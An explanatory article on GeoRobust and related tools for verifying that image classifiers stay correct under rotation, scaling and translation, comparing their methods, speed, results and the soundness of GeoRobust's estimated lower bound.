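# GeoRobust: Wang, Xu, Ruan and Huang on verifying large image classifiers against rotation, scaling and translation

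## What it means to verify a classifier against rotation and scaling

GeoRobust is a method and open-source tool for checking whether an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes, still classifies an image correctly after it is rotated, rescaled or shifted. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (2023), Fu Wang and Wenjie Ruan of the University of Exeter and Peipei Xu and Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool look for the combination of these changes that most lowers a large network's confidence in the right class. If the network still classifies the image correctly under the worst combination, it does so under every combination in the range being checked.

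A classifier is geometrically robust on a given image if its answer stays correct under every rotation, scaling and translation within stated ranges. In their main tests, Wang and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 20° either way, size changes of up to 10%, and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels along each axis. Each possible transformation is a point in a four-dimensional box, called the parameter space, whose dimensions are angle, scale, horizontal shift and vertical shift. Verification has to cover all of the infinitely many points in this box, whereas testing covers only some of them.

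### Small rotations that fool classifiers

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how much such changes reduce a network's accuracy. They allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size on the standard datasets MNIST (small handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). They compared several ways of choosing the transformation. They picked one at random, or drew ten at random and kept the worst. They also used a gradient attack, which took 200 steps in the direction that locally increased the network's error, and a grid search, which tried 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks under these transformations.

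| Choice of transformation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One at random | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient attack | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten at random | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The gradient attack's weakness was surprising because gradients reliably find harmful changes when an attacker can alter individual pixels. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the network's error against angle and shift and found a surface with many low peaks and, on MNIST, large flat regions. An attack that only climbs from its starting point gets stuck on such a surface. Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised accuracy under grid search to 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only to 32.9% on ImageNet. The loss of image corners during rotation did not explain the errors. When the researchers placed each image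 on a larger black canvas so that no part fell outside the frame, the ImageNet network's accuracy was even lower, at 15.4%.

Grid search can miss angles that fool a network. It tests 31 angles spaced 2° apart, but harmful and harmless angles alternate, so a network that is correct at every tested angle may still fail between them. The accuracies in the last row are therefore upper limits on the networks' accuracy in the true worst case.

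### The transformed image and the margin

To close that gap one needs to know exactly how a transformed image depends on the angle, scale and shift. Software builds the new image one output pixel at a time, working backwards. For an output pixel at position (x′, y′), Wang and colleagues compute a source point (x, y) in the original image:

x = λ cos γ · x′ − sin γ · y′ + t₁

y = sin γ · x′ + λ cos γ · y′ + t₂

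Here γ is the angle, λ the scaling factor, and t₁ and t₂ are the two shifts. (The usual formula multiplies the sines by λ as well. As printed, the formula still rotates and scales, but by slightly different amounts from those named: settings of 20° and 1.1 give about 18.3° and 1.09.)

The source point rarely falls exactly on a pixel, so the software uses bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels in which closer pixels count more. Suppose the source point is (10.3, 20.6). The pixels in column 10 receive weights of 0.28 and 0.42, and those in column 11 receive 0.12 and 0.18. If column 10 is black (0) and column 11 is white (1), the output pixel has a brightness of 0.30. As the angle grows, the source point moves across the original image and the brightness changes continuously.

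The network then gives the transformed image one score per class. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the correct class scores 8.1 and the runner-up scores 6.4, the margin is 1.7. The classification is correct as long as the margin is above zero, so verifying a classifier on an image means showing that the minimum margin over the whole parameter space is above zero. This can be done without computing the minimum itself, by finding a positive lower bound, a number that the margin never falls below anywhere in the space.

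Verification covers one image at a time, so researchers report verified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and the verifier declares robust over the whole range.

### Lipschitz constants and soundness

A sample gives the margin at one setting only. To say something about the settings around it, one needs a limit on how fast the margin can change. Such a limit is a Lipschitz constant: a number L such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the function's value by more than L times d. Suppose the margin is 2.0 at an angle of 10° and L is 0.5 per degree. Then at every angle between 7° and 13° the margin is at least

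2.0 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5

and one query has settled an interval of 6°. Enough such samples can cover the whole range.

This reasoning depends on the constant being valid. If the margin can actually change by 1 per degree, the same calculation gives 2.0 − 3 = −1, and the sample no longer rules out a wrong answer at 7° or 13°. A verifier is sound if it never declares an image robust when a harmful transformation exists in the range, and a constant that is too small makes it unsound. A constant that is too large keeps the verifier sound but makes it take more samples or fail to verify images that are robust. The verified accuracy from a sound verifier can therefore understate a network's robustness but cannot overstate it.

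Finding a valid constant for a large network is hard. Wang and colleagues note that computing the smallest one exactly is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. The verifiers that existed before 2023 each avoided this problem in some way.

### Exhaustive search

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, avoided the constant by making the number of images finite. Their tool, VeriVis, rounds each pixel's new position to the nearest whole pixel instead of interpolating. As the angle grows, a pixel travels along a circular arc, and its rounded position changes only when the arc crosses a line halfway between two rows or columns. VeriVis lists every angle at which any pixel crosses such a line. The image stays the same between neighbouring angles on the list, so one query per interval covers every rotation.

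This is a complete check of the network as it stands. It needs only the network's outputs on chosen inputs (black-box access), and Pei and colleagues could run some of their other checks on commercial vision services whose workings they did not know. However, it can require many queries. Rotating a 224-by-224-pixel image by up to 2° either way produces up to 95,496 distinct images, whereas the grid of Engstrom and colleagues has three angles in that range. At 299 by 299 pixels, the maximum is 225,552 images. Checking rotation for one image took an average of 714.5 seconds with VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, on a laptop with a graphics processor.

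VeriVis becomes impractical for combined transformations because it pairs every setting of one with every setting of the other. Scaling by up to 1% has up to 244,036 settings at 224 by 224 pixels, so combining it with the 2° rotation could produce some 23 billion images to try. At the 5.9 milliseconds per image that Pei and colleagues measured for VGG-19, checking them all would take more than four years for a single photograph.

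The guarantee also no longer holds once the software interpolates, because brightness then varies continuously with the angle. The set of possible images becomes uncountable, as Balunović, Baader and colleagues point out in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, so no list can contain them all.

### Bound propagation

Another family of methods passes ranges of pixel values through the network instead of individual images. In bound propagation, a verifier starts with a lower and an upper limit on every pixel and uses them to compute limits on every value in the first layer of the network, then the second, and so on to the output. If the lowest possible score of the correct class still exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the image is verified.

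Researchers developed these tools to verify classifiers against attackers who may change each pixel by a small amount, but limits on each pixel's change describe rotation badly. Suppose an image shows a thin white line on a black background. Rotating it a few degrees moves the line off some pixels and onto others, so many pixels change from black to white or back. The picture looks almost the same to a person, but the limits on those pixels now run from 0 to 1. The limits also don't account for the pixels moving together, so they allow images in which the line has vanished or become a broad white patch, although no rotation produces either. The verifier has to prove the answer correct for these images too, and usually fails. When Balunović and colleagues gave a verifier such limits for shifts of up to two pixels on MNIST, it could not verify any image.

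Their own system, DeepG, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2019, uses limits that rise or fall as the angle changes. Their worked example uses one pixel of an MNIST digit, for angles φ between 0 and π/4 radians (45°).

1. DeepG samples the pixel's brightness at a few angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians it is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear programme, a standard optimisation routine, then fits the closest straight line that lies on or below all five points, which is 1.07 − 0.9φ. This line is not yet a valid limit. At φ = 0 it stands at 1.07, which is brighter than white.
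2. DeepG works out how far the line can rise above the true brightness anywhere in the range. It evaluates the excess at the centre of an interval of angles and adds half the interval's width times an upper limit on the slope. It obtains the slope limit from the interpolation formula itself, by differentiating it with whole intervals in place of single numbers, so the limit holds at every angle and not only at the samples. It keeps splitting the least certain interval until the answer is within a set tolerance. Here the excess is 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
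3. DeepG lowers the line by the sum of the two. The result, 0.97 − 0.9φ, lies below the true brightness at every angle in the range. An upper limit follows in the same way.

DeepG repeats this for every pixel and passes the limits to an existing verifier, DeepPoly, which propagates them through the network. When an image is verified, the result holds with certainty for the unmodified network. DeepG can also verify combinations of transformations. However, the verifier needs full access to the network's weights, and its limits loosen from layer to layer, so the network may or may not be robust on an image that fails verification. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network with shifts of up to two pixels, DeepG verified 12% of images and a random attack fooled the network on 52%, which leaves about a third undecided. Training on shifted images and on pixel noise chosen to cause errors raised the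 verified share to 77%.

The main networks in these experiments had 9,618 and 45,216 neurons. In the reports published by NeurIPS (2019), one referee called them extremely small, and another worried about how much computation it would take to solve a linear programme for every pixel and every subdivision of the range. But in tests on two larger CIFAR-10 networks, with 312,000 and 558,000 neurons and rotations of only 2° either way, computing the pixel limits took much less time than propagating them through the network. Computing them took 25 seconds on average, while propagating them took 528 seconds per image for the smaller network and 1,652 for the larger.

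One referee also raised an objection that applies to every method here. A limit on pixel changes is usually small enough to preserve what an image means, but the definition of a geometric range doesn't ensure this. For example, a mirrored 2 can pass for a 5. Whoever chooses the ranges has to make sure that the correct answer stays the same across them.

### Randomised smoothing

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, reached ImageNet by changing the classifier. Randomised smoothing replaces a network by its majority vote over many randomly perturbed copies of the input. For rotation, TSS adds Gaussian noise to the pixels. If the winning class takes at least a share p₁ of the votes and every other class at most p₂, then the vote cannot change for any image within a distance

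R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

of the original, where σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.64.

Voting over random angles would require two rotations of 15° to equal one of 30°, which they do not, because interpolation blurs the image at each rotation. Voting over pixel noise does not have this problem, but a radius of 0.64 is far too small to contain a rotation of 30°. Li and colleagues therefore cut the range into many small steps. TSS takes a vote at each of a series of sampled angles and computes an upper limit on the distance between any rotated image in the range and the nearest sampled one. If this limit is smaller than R at every sampled angle, and every vote is for the correct class, the whole range is safe.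 TSS computes the limit from a second, finer series of angles and a Lipschitz constant calculated from the image's own pixels. The finer series takes little computation because it requires no queries to the network. Rotation also moves padding in and out at the corners, causing abrupt jumps in brightness, so TSS blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, which removes 21% of the area of a square image.

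The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the underlying network, and it has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because TSS estimates the vote shares from samples. TSS needs only the network's outputs. It uses up to 10,000 noisy copies for each sampled angle, stopping as soon as the outcome is clear. An ImageNet image takes roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy. For rotations of up to 30° on ImageNet, Li and colleagues verified 30.4% of images, but the smoothed classifier was right on only 46.2% of unrotated ones, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. Halving the noise raised this accuracy to 55.6% but cut the verified share to 9.8%. Smoothing hardly improved resistance to the strongest attacks they tried, under which the ordinary network was still right on 37.0% of images and the smoothed one on 37.8%.

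DeepG and TSS both apply their Lipschitz constants to the image transformation, whose formula is known, and use other methods for the network. Neither identifies the most harmful transformation. DeepG could combine transformations but was slow even on mid-sized networks, while TSS worked on ImageNet but did not combine rotation with scaling. Wang and colleagues wanted to find both the worst combination of transformations and a lower bound on the margin for an unmodified ImageNet network, using only its outputs. GeoRobust therefore searches the margin as a function of the transformation. Because that function includes the network, GeoRobust has to estimate from its own samples how fast the margin can change.

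## How GeoRobust searches, and whether its answer is a proof

The idea of estimating a network's steepest slope from samples predates GeoRobust. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) introduced DeepGO, a tool that finds the lowest and highest values of a network's output over a range of inputs. Ruan and Huang later worked on GeoRobust.

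Suppose DeepGO is looking for the minimum of an output w as a single input varies between a and b. It queries the network at both ends. The output cannot change faster than its Lipschitz constant K, so a line falling from the left end with slope K stays below the true output, and so does a line falling from the right end. The two lines meet at the height

z = (w(a) + w(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2

and the output cannot go lower than z anywhere between a and b. DeepGO then queries the network at the input where the lines meet, which splits the interval in two and replaces the low point with two higher ones. It keeps splitting the interval with the lowest such point, so the lower bound rises, while the lowest output found so far is an upper limit on the minimum. The search ends when the two are within a set tolerance. If K is valid, the lower bound holds however early the search stops.

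Ruan and colleagues proved that several common types of network layer have a finite Lipschitz constant. The search also needs a value for this constant, K, which DeepGO in practice estimates by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring samples by a factor η greater than 1. When several inputs vary, DeepGO nests one search inside another, so each query of the outer search requires a complete inner search. If each search took 20 queries, four inputs would take 160,000. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), this restricts the number of inputs DeepGO can vary. An image has thousands of pixels, but rotation, scaling and translation together have only four settings, so searching over the settings is much more practical than searching over the pixels.

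### Dividing the parameter space into thirds

Wang and colleagues based their search on DIRECT, an algorithm that Jones, Perttunen and Stuckman published in 1993. DIRECT finds the global minimum of a function without requiring its Lipschitz constant.

GeoRobust first rescales the parameter space to a box with sides of length 1 and queries the margin at its centre, which is the untransformed image. It then queries two more points in each dimension, a third of the box's width to either side of the centre, which takes eight queries in four dimensions. GeoRobust cuts the box into thirds along the dimension that produced the lowest new margin, then cuts the middle piece into thirds along the dimension with the next lowest, and so on. In four dimensions this produces nine smaller boxes, each with a queried point at its centre. This order leaves the lowest margins in the largest boxes, which makes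 GeoRobust more likely to explore around them.

The next step is to choose which boxes to divide further. If K were known, the lowest margin that a box could contain would be about

ℓ(c) − Kσ

where ℓ(c) is the margin at the centre and σ is half the length of the longest side. A large K favours large boxes, in which the margin has more room to fall. A small K favours boxes whose centres already have low margins. DIRECT picks every box that would be the best choice for some positive K, as long as the possible improvement on the lowest margin so far is not negligible. Suppose there are two boxes, a large one with σ = 1/6 and a margin of 1.4, and a small one with σ = 1/18 and a margin of 0.5. The small box is the better choice for any K below 8.1 and the large box for any K above it, so DIRECT divides both. In this way it refines the best region found so far and still explores the rest.

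Wang and colleagues changed this step to suit graphics processors, which can run a network on a batch of images almost as quickly as on one. Among boxes of the same size, DIRECT considers only the one with the lowest margin. GeoRobust considers up to α of them, the "α candidate set", ranked by how wide a range of K values would favour each. With α = 2, the setting in most of the experiments, GeoRobust makes more queries per iteration but needs fewer iterations to find the minimum.

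GeoRobust stops when it reaches a set number of iterations or queries, or has no suitable boxes left to divide. It can cut each side at most D times, where D is a set depth limit. With D = 6, the smallest boxes are 1/729 of the original width, which is about 0.05° for rotations of up to 20° either way. Covering the whole four-dimensional space with boxes this small would take 3²⁴ queries, or about 282 billion. For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues allowed 150 iterations and 2,000 or 3,000 queries per image.

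### The guarantee of convergence

The case for calling this verification starts with Lemma 1, which limits how fast the transformed image can change as each setting changes. Under bilinear interpolation, moving a source point by one pixel along either axis changes the brightness by at most the full difference between black and white. The source point also moves at a limited rate as the settings change. For the scaling factor, multiplying these limits gives at most W + H per unit of scale, where W and H are the image's width and height in pixels. For a 224-by-224-pixel image this is 448, which is loose enough to allow a 1% change in size to turn any pixel from black to white. But the argument only needs the limit to be finite. If the network also has a finite Lipschitz constant, then so does the margin as a function of the four settings.

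GeoRobust divides at least one of the largest remaining boxes in every iteration, so it cannot neglect any region forever. Theorem 1 turns this into a rate. After T iterations in n dimensions, the lowest margin found exceeds the true minimum by less than

K(T + 1)^(−1/n)

where K is the Lipschitz constant on the rescaled box. GeoRobust's negative results don't even depend on the theorem: if it finds a transformation with a margin below zero, anyone can apply that transformation to the image and see the network's mistake.

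The theorem's error bound is much looser in four dimensions than in one. Suppose the margin can change by up to 0.2 per degree over a range of 60°, so that K = 12. With rotation alone, 150 iterations bring the error below 12/151, or about 0.08. With four settings and the same K, 150 iterations guarantee only an error below about 0.29K, or 3.4, which could easily be larger than the margin on the original image. Guaranteeing 0.08 would take about 520 million iterations. The actual error may be far smaller, since the proof assumes that GeoRobust divides only one box per iteration and it usually divides several. But the four-dimensional searches on ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, used only about 1,300 queries per image, which is enough for an even grid with six values of each setting.

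### The lower bound

Theorem 1 cannot by itself verify an image, because K is unknown. GeoRobust therefore computes a separate lower bound from its samples:

ℓ* = ℓ(c₀) − K̂σ̄₀

Here ℓ(c₀) is the lowest margin found so far, K̂ is the steepest slope between any box's centre and the new points queried around it, and σ̄₀ is half the width of the box where that margin was found, summed over all dimensions. GeoRobust declares the image robust if ℓ* is above zero. It can compute ℓ* after any iteration, so a user can stop the search early and still get an answer.

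An invented example with rotations of up to 30° either way shows how this works. GeoRobust finds a margin of 2.0 at 0°, 1.4 at −20° and 0.5 at +20°. The steepest slope is (2.0 − 0.5)/20 = 0.075 per degree. The lowest margin is at the centre of a box that runs from 10° to 30°, so

ℓ* = 0.5 − 0.075 × 10 = −0.25

and the image remains undecided. GeoRobust divides this box, querying 13.3° and 26.7°, and finds margins of 0.9 and 0.6. The new slopes are gentler than 0.075, and the box around +20° now extends only 3.3° either way. The lower bound becomes

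ℓ* = 0.5 − 0.075 × 3.3 = 0.25

and GeoRobust declares the image robust.

Whether this is correct depends on how fast the margin can change. The table gives the lowest margin each box could contain if the steepest slope were 0.075 per degree, as observed, and if it were 0.2 per degree.

| Range of angles | Margin at centre | Lowest possible at 0.075 per degree | Lowest possible at 0.2 per degree |
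|---|---|---|---|
| −30° to −10° | 1.4 | 0.65 | −0.60 |
| −10° to 10° | 2.0 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 10° to 16.7° | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| 16.7° to 23.3° | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| 23.3° to 30° | 0.6 | 0.35 | −0.07 |

If the margin can change by as much as 0.2 per degree, the samples no longer rule out a misclassification. The margin could fall from 0.5 at 20° to −0.12 at about 23.1°, then rise to 0.6 at 26.7°. In that case, GeoRobust would have verified an image that the network misclassifies at 23.1°.

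### Why the bound can be wrong

The slope between two samples is the average rate of change between them, so it can never exceed the true maximum and is usually below it. A narrow dip that lies entirely between samples does not affect K̂. This method can therefore err only by underestimating the constant, and an underestimate makes a verifier unsound.

When several settings vary, GeoRobust applies the steepest slope from any one of them to all of them, although the margin may change much more slowly with the others. This exaggerates how far the margin could fall, which may offset the underestimate but isn't guaranteed to. When only rotation varies, there is no such exaggeration to offset the underestimate.

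A second gap would remain even if K̂ were exact. The formula covers only the box with the lowest margin at its centre, but a larger box elsewhere could contain a lower margin. If the margin at −20° had been 0.7 instead of 1.4, the steepest slope would still be 0.075 and GeoRobust's bound would still be 0.25. But the undivided box from −30° to −10° could contain a margin as low as 0.7 − 0.75 = −0.05. A valid bound must be the lowest result over all boxes. DeepG takes this minimum when it corrects its pixel limits, using a slope limit that holds at every angle.

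Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge these limits. They call ℓ* an estimate and say it lies at or below the true minimum "as long as GeoRobust can locate" the box containing that minimum. This condition is hard to check, since knowing which box that is is most of the problem. Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee a valid lower bound. In the example, the dip at 23.1° lies inside the box from 16.7° to 23.3°, so GeoRobust has found the right box, but its bound of 0.25 is above the true minimum of −0.12.

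They also say that proving a particular network Lipschitz continuous is beyond the scope of their paper, and cite earlier proofs for convolutional networks and vision transformers. This is reasonable for the convergence theorem, which needs only a finite constant. But the lower bound needs a number at least as large as that constant, and proving that the constant exists does not provide that number. In a table comparing GeoRobust with seven other methods, they list it as the only one that guarantees both a lower bound and the worst-case transformation. Nothing they prove establishes the first guarantee, and the second holds only in the limit of a long search.

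In GeoRobust's experiments on ResNet50, the estimated bound kept changing after the search had settled on its minimum, because later samples revealed steeper slopes. The estimate therefore differs from a valid lower bound, which more samples can raise but never invalidate.

GeoRobust's formula leaves out DeepGO's factor η, which was a partial safeguard. In the example, any factor below 2 would still have led to the wrong verdict, and a valid constant would have required a factor of about 2.7. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023), by Zhang, Ruan and colleagues including Wang, Xu and Huang, kept the factor in DeepAgn, a related black-box tool that also handles recurrent networks. DeepGO and DeepAgn are both justified on the grounds that η times the steepest observed slope exceeds the true constant once the samples are dense enough. This explains why the search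 eventually converges, but a user cannot tell from it whether the samples were dense enough when the search stopped.

The best evidence for GeoRobust's positive verdicts is therefore experimental. Wang and colleagues compared them with grid searches and obtained the same verified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But a grid search also relies on samples, so it could miss the same narrow dips.

### Testing verifiers with hidden errors

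A better test would use networks with errors that are known in advance but hard to find. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides such a test for verifiers in general, because even a tool based on a correct proof may contain programming errors. In a 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported every instance in a set of vision-transformer problems as verified. No other tool had found a counterexample, so nobody could show from the results alone that Marabou was wrong. The organisers later traced the result to a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

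To plant an error, Zhou and colleagues choose a wrong class and a random change to an image's pixels within the allowed limits. They train a network to give that class on the changed image, but only by a small margin, since a large error is easier to find. They also train it to classify correctly the changed images that gradient attacks find during training. Afterwards they discard any planted error that a stronger attack can find. This left 206 hidden errors in 26 networks. A verifier that declares any of these cases robust is wrong. The test exposed bugs in three leading tools, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

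The annual verification competition VNN-COMP has since adopted SoundnessBench. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every SoundnessBench case in that year's contest had a counterexample. The benchmark appears again in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

### H²V

Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, used SoundnessBench to test H²V, a later search method for geometric robustness. H²V reduces the four-dimensional problem to one dimension by searching along a Hilbert curve, a continuous line that winds through the whole parameter space.

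This changes the kind of limit that the search needs. Two points close together on the curve are also close in the parameter space, but a short step along the curve can cover a relatively large distance in the space. In n dimensions, a step of length s moves the settings by at most a constant times s^(1/n), so the margin changes by at most

H · s^(1/n)

for some number H, called a Hölder constant. In four dimensions, making the step 10,000 times shorter reduces this limit only tenfold. H²V uses H to construct a lower bound and, like GeoRobust, estimates the constant as it searches.

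Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the risk more directly, writing that their search, "in common with current methods", could in theory settle on a local minimum and so declare an image robust when it is not. They identify conditions under which H²V is provably sound and add heuristics to reduce the risk elsewhere. On a large set of problems from SoundnessBench and VNN-COMP, they found no incorrect verdicts.

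The SoundnessBench result is stronger evidence than agreement with a grid, because the planted errors exist whether or not anyone finds them. The VNN-COMP problems are a weaker check, since the true answer to the hardest ones is often unknown. But SoundnessBench changes individual pixels rather than rotating or rescaling the image, and the competition's version uses small networks. H²V is mainly applied to much larger networks. Zhang and colleagues used it to check the geometric robustness of ImageNet classifiers from ResNet34 to ResNet152, as well as vision transformers and networks that classify video. An error-free record on the benchmarks makes mistakes on these networks less likely, but it can't guarantee correct answers where the soundness conditions do not hold.

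Some applications need a stronger guarantee. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. They require a deterministic guarantee, so they rule out H²V, which they class as unsound. They do not cite GeoRobust, but its lower bound would fail the same requirement.

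Kouvaros and Lomuscio, who co-wrote H²V, have also taken the stricter approach, in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026), written with researchers at the aircraft company Joby Aviation. They verified networks against changes in a camera's viewpoint. They compute a valid upper limit on the Lipschitz constant from the formula for each pixel's brightness, and use a verifier that propagates bounds through the layers for the network itself.

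## Speed and scale compared with other verifiers

Wang and colleagues first tested GeoRobust on MNIST and CIFAR-10, testing rotation and scaling separately. They used networks that Li and colleagues had trained for TSS, and took the other verifiers' results from earlier papers. As a reference, they ran a grid search with 2,000 settings per image. The table gives the verified accuracy, which for grid search is the share of images on which it found no error.

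| Dataset and range | GeoRobust | TSS | DeepG | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 50° | 98.2% | 97.4% | at most 85.8% | 98.2% |
| MNIST, scaling up to 30% | 99.2% | 97.2% | 85.0% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74.8% | 70.6% | 62.5% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 30° | 66.4% | 63.6% | 10.6% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 30% | 63.4% | 58.8% | 0.0% | 63.4% |

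GeoRobust agrees with grid search in every row, but in this experiment it was nearly a grid search itself. With the depth limit set to 5, it could divide the range into at most 3⁵ = 243 pieces, and it made 244 queries per image on average, so it queried practically every piece. For rotations of up to 30° either way, this is a grid with steps of about 0.25°, while the reference grid had steps of 0.03°. GeoRobust's lower bound also made little difference, because it was below the lowest margin by only the steepest observed slope times 0.12°, half the width of a piece. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether GeoRobust can find the minimum without searching the whole range.

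The comparison with TSS probably involves two different classifiers. TSS verifies the smoothed classifier, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether GeoRobust queried that classifier or the plain network underneath it. GeoRobust's speed suggests the plain network. It took 0.72 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, or about three milliseconds per query, whereas a single answer from the smoothed classifier can require thousands of runs of a 101-layer network. If the classifiers did differ, GeoRobust's lead of 66.4% to 63.6% doesn't show that it is the better verifier. The plain network may be more robust than the smoothed classifier, or GeoRobust's estimated bound may have passed images that a valid bound would not have passed.

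The DeepG figures come from different networks. Li and colleagues ran DeepG on the networks supplied with its code and chose settings that made it spend roughly 1,000 seconds per image, so the 10.6% reflects different training and limited computing time as well as the method. DeepG's MNIST figure is "at most 85.8%" because the test covered rotations of up to 30°, and widening the range to 50° could only lower the result.

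### Combined transformations on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues had also planned to use Li and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers, but could not reload them properly. The rotation classifier was right on only 20.8% of untransformed images, compared with the reported 46.2%, and the scaling classifier on 26.6%, compared with 50.8%. Smoothing may explain these gaps too. Li and colleagues reported the accuracy of the vote, and they trained the ImageNet networks on images with strong noise (σ = 0.5), so the networks may do badly on clean images. On CIFAR-10, where the noise was only 0.05 or 0.12, the reloaded networks came within two percentage points of the reported accuracy.

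Wang et al. switched to a standard ResNet50 with 74% accuracy and compared GeoRobust with grid search and random sampling. They used the ranges given earlier (rotation up to 20°, scaling up to 10% and translation up to 22.4 pixels).

| Transformations | GeoRobust | Random sampling | Grid search | GeoRobust queries | Grid queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 58% | 58% | 58% | 667 | 2,000 |
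| Scaling | 59% | 59% | 59% | 679 | 2,000 |
| Translation | 57% | 57% | 59% | 1,046 | 5,000 |
| Rotation and scaling | 54% | 56% | 56% | 1,096 | 5,000 |
| Rotation and translation | 46% | 51% | 49% | 1,187 | 10,000 |
| Scaling and translation | 57% | 60% | 57% | 1,170 | 10,000 |
| All three | 46% | 49% | 46% | 1,295 | 100,000 |

The last row is the best evidence for GeoRobust's search. With four settings, GeoRobust can query only a tiny fraction of the possible boxes, yet it matched a grid search that used 77 times as many queries. GeoRobust took 4.5 seconds per image, while the grid took 251. Random sampling took 19 seconds and 8,000 queries but missed errors that the other two found. For rotation or scaling alone, GeoRobust again came close to an exhaustive grid, using nearly 700 of 729 possible queries.

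The grid is an imperfect reference, however, because 100,000 points spread over four settings allow only about 18 values of each, leaving neighbouring angles more than 2° apart. Where GeoRobust's figure is lower than the grid's, as for rotation with translation, GeoRobust may have found errors that the grid missed, or its lower bound may have fallen below zero on images that are robust. The percentages don't distinguish these cases, and they are all whole numbers, which suggests a sample of about 100 images, so a difference of three points may be only three images.

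Wang and colleagues also varied the depth limit D and the number α of equally sized boxes that GeoRobust may divide in each iteration. A greater depth brought the lowest margin closer to the one found with a grid of 250,000 points, and a larger α reduced the number of iterations. Going from α = 1 and D = 5 to α = 3 and D = 7 raised the time per image from 6.9 to 16.1 seconds.

For a single transformation on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues compare GeoRobust's 2.4 seconds per image with 1,201 seconds for TSS. The TSS figure is for scaling of up to 30%, three times GeoRobust's range, and Li and colleagues timed TSS on a different graphics card. For rotations of up to 30°, TSS took 2,358 seconds. Much of the difference arises because TSS needs a vote over many noisy copies of the image at each sampled setting, whereas GeoRobust runs the network once per setting. The extra computation lets TSS limit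 the chance of a wrong verdict, while GeoRobust's estimate has no known error rate.

### Eighteen ImageNet classifiers

In their third experiment, Wang and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet classifiers against all three transformations. The average time per image ranged from 3.1 to 11.0 seconds. The largest network, a vision transformer with about 300 million parameters, took 10.4 seconds. A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table shows 11 of the 18 networks in order of size. Accuracy under attack is presumably the share of images still classified correctly under the worst transformation that GeoRobust found. Verified accuracy also requires a positive lower bound, so the difference between the two is the share of undecided images.

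| Network | Parameters (millions) | Untransformed | Under attack | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gMLP | 19 | 78.0% | 40.8% | 36.8% |
| ResNet34 | 22 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| ResNet50 | 26 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% |
| ResNet101 | 45 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |
| ResNet152 | 60 | 79.4% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| BEiT | 65 | 83.8% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| WideResNet50 | 69 | 81.6% | 49.4% | 40.0% |
| ViT (16-pixel patches) | 86 | 81.4% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
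| Swin | 88 | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| Large BEiT | 230 | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |
| Large ViT | 300 | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% |

The full table offers little support for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that networks with more parameters tend to be more robust. The rank correlation between size and verified accuracy is 0.09, on a scale where 1 means the networks fall in the same order on both measures and 0 means no relation. The linear correlation is 0.36, but it drops to −0.08 without the two largest networks. Between size and accuracy under attack, the rank correlation is 0.23 and the linear correlation is 0.40. With 18 networks, a linear correlation has to exceed about 0.47 to be significant at the 5% level.

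Comparisons within a family are more favourable to the claim. Large ViT and Large BEiT each have a verified accuracy about six points higher than their smaller versions. But other differences between models matter more than size. BEiT is smaller than ViT, but its verified accuracy is 18 points higher. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because BEiT is first trained to fill in hidden parts of images. A ViT that divides the image into 32-pixel patches has almost the same number of parameters as the one with 16-pixel patches, but a verified accuracy of only 19.0%.

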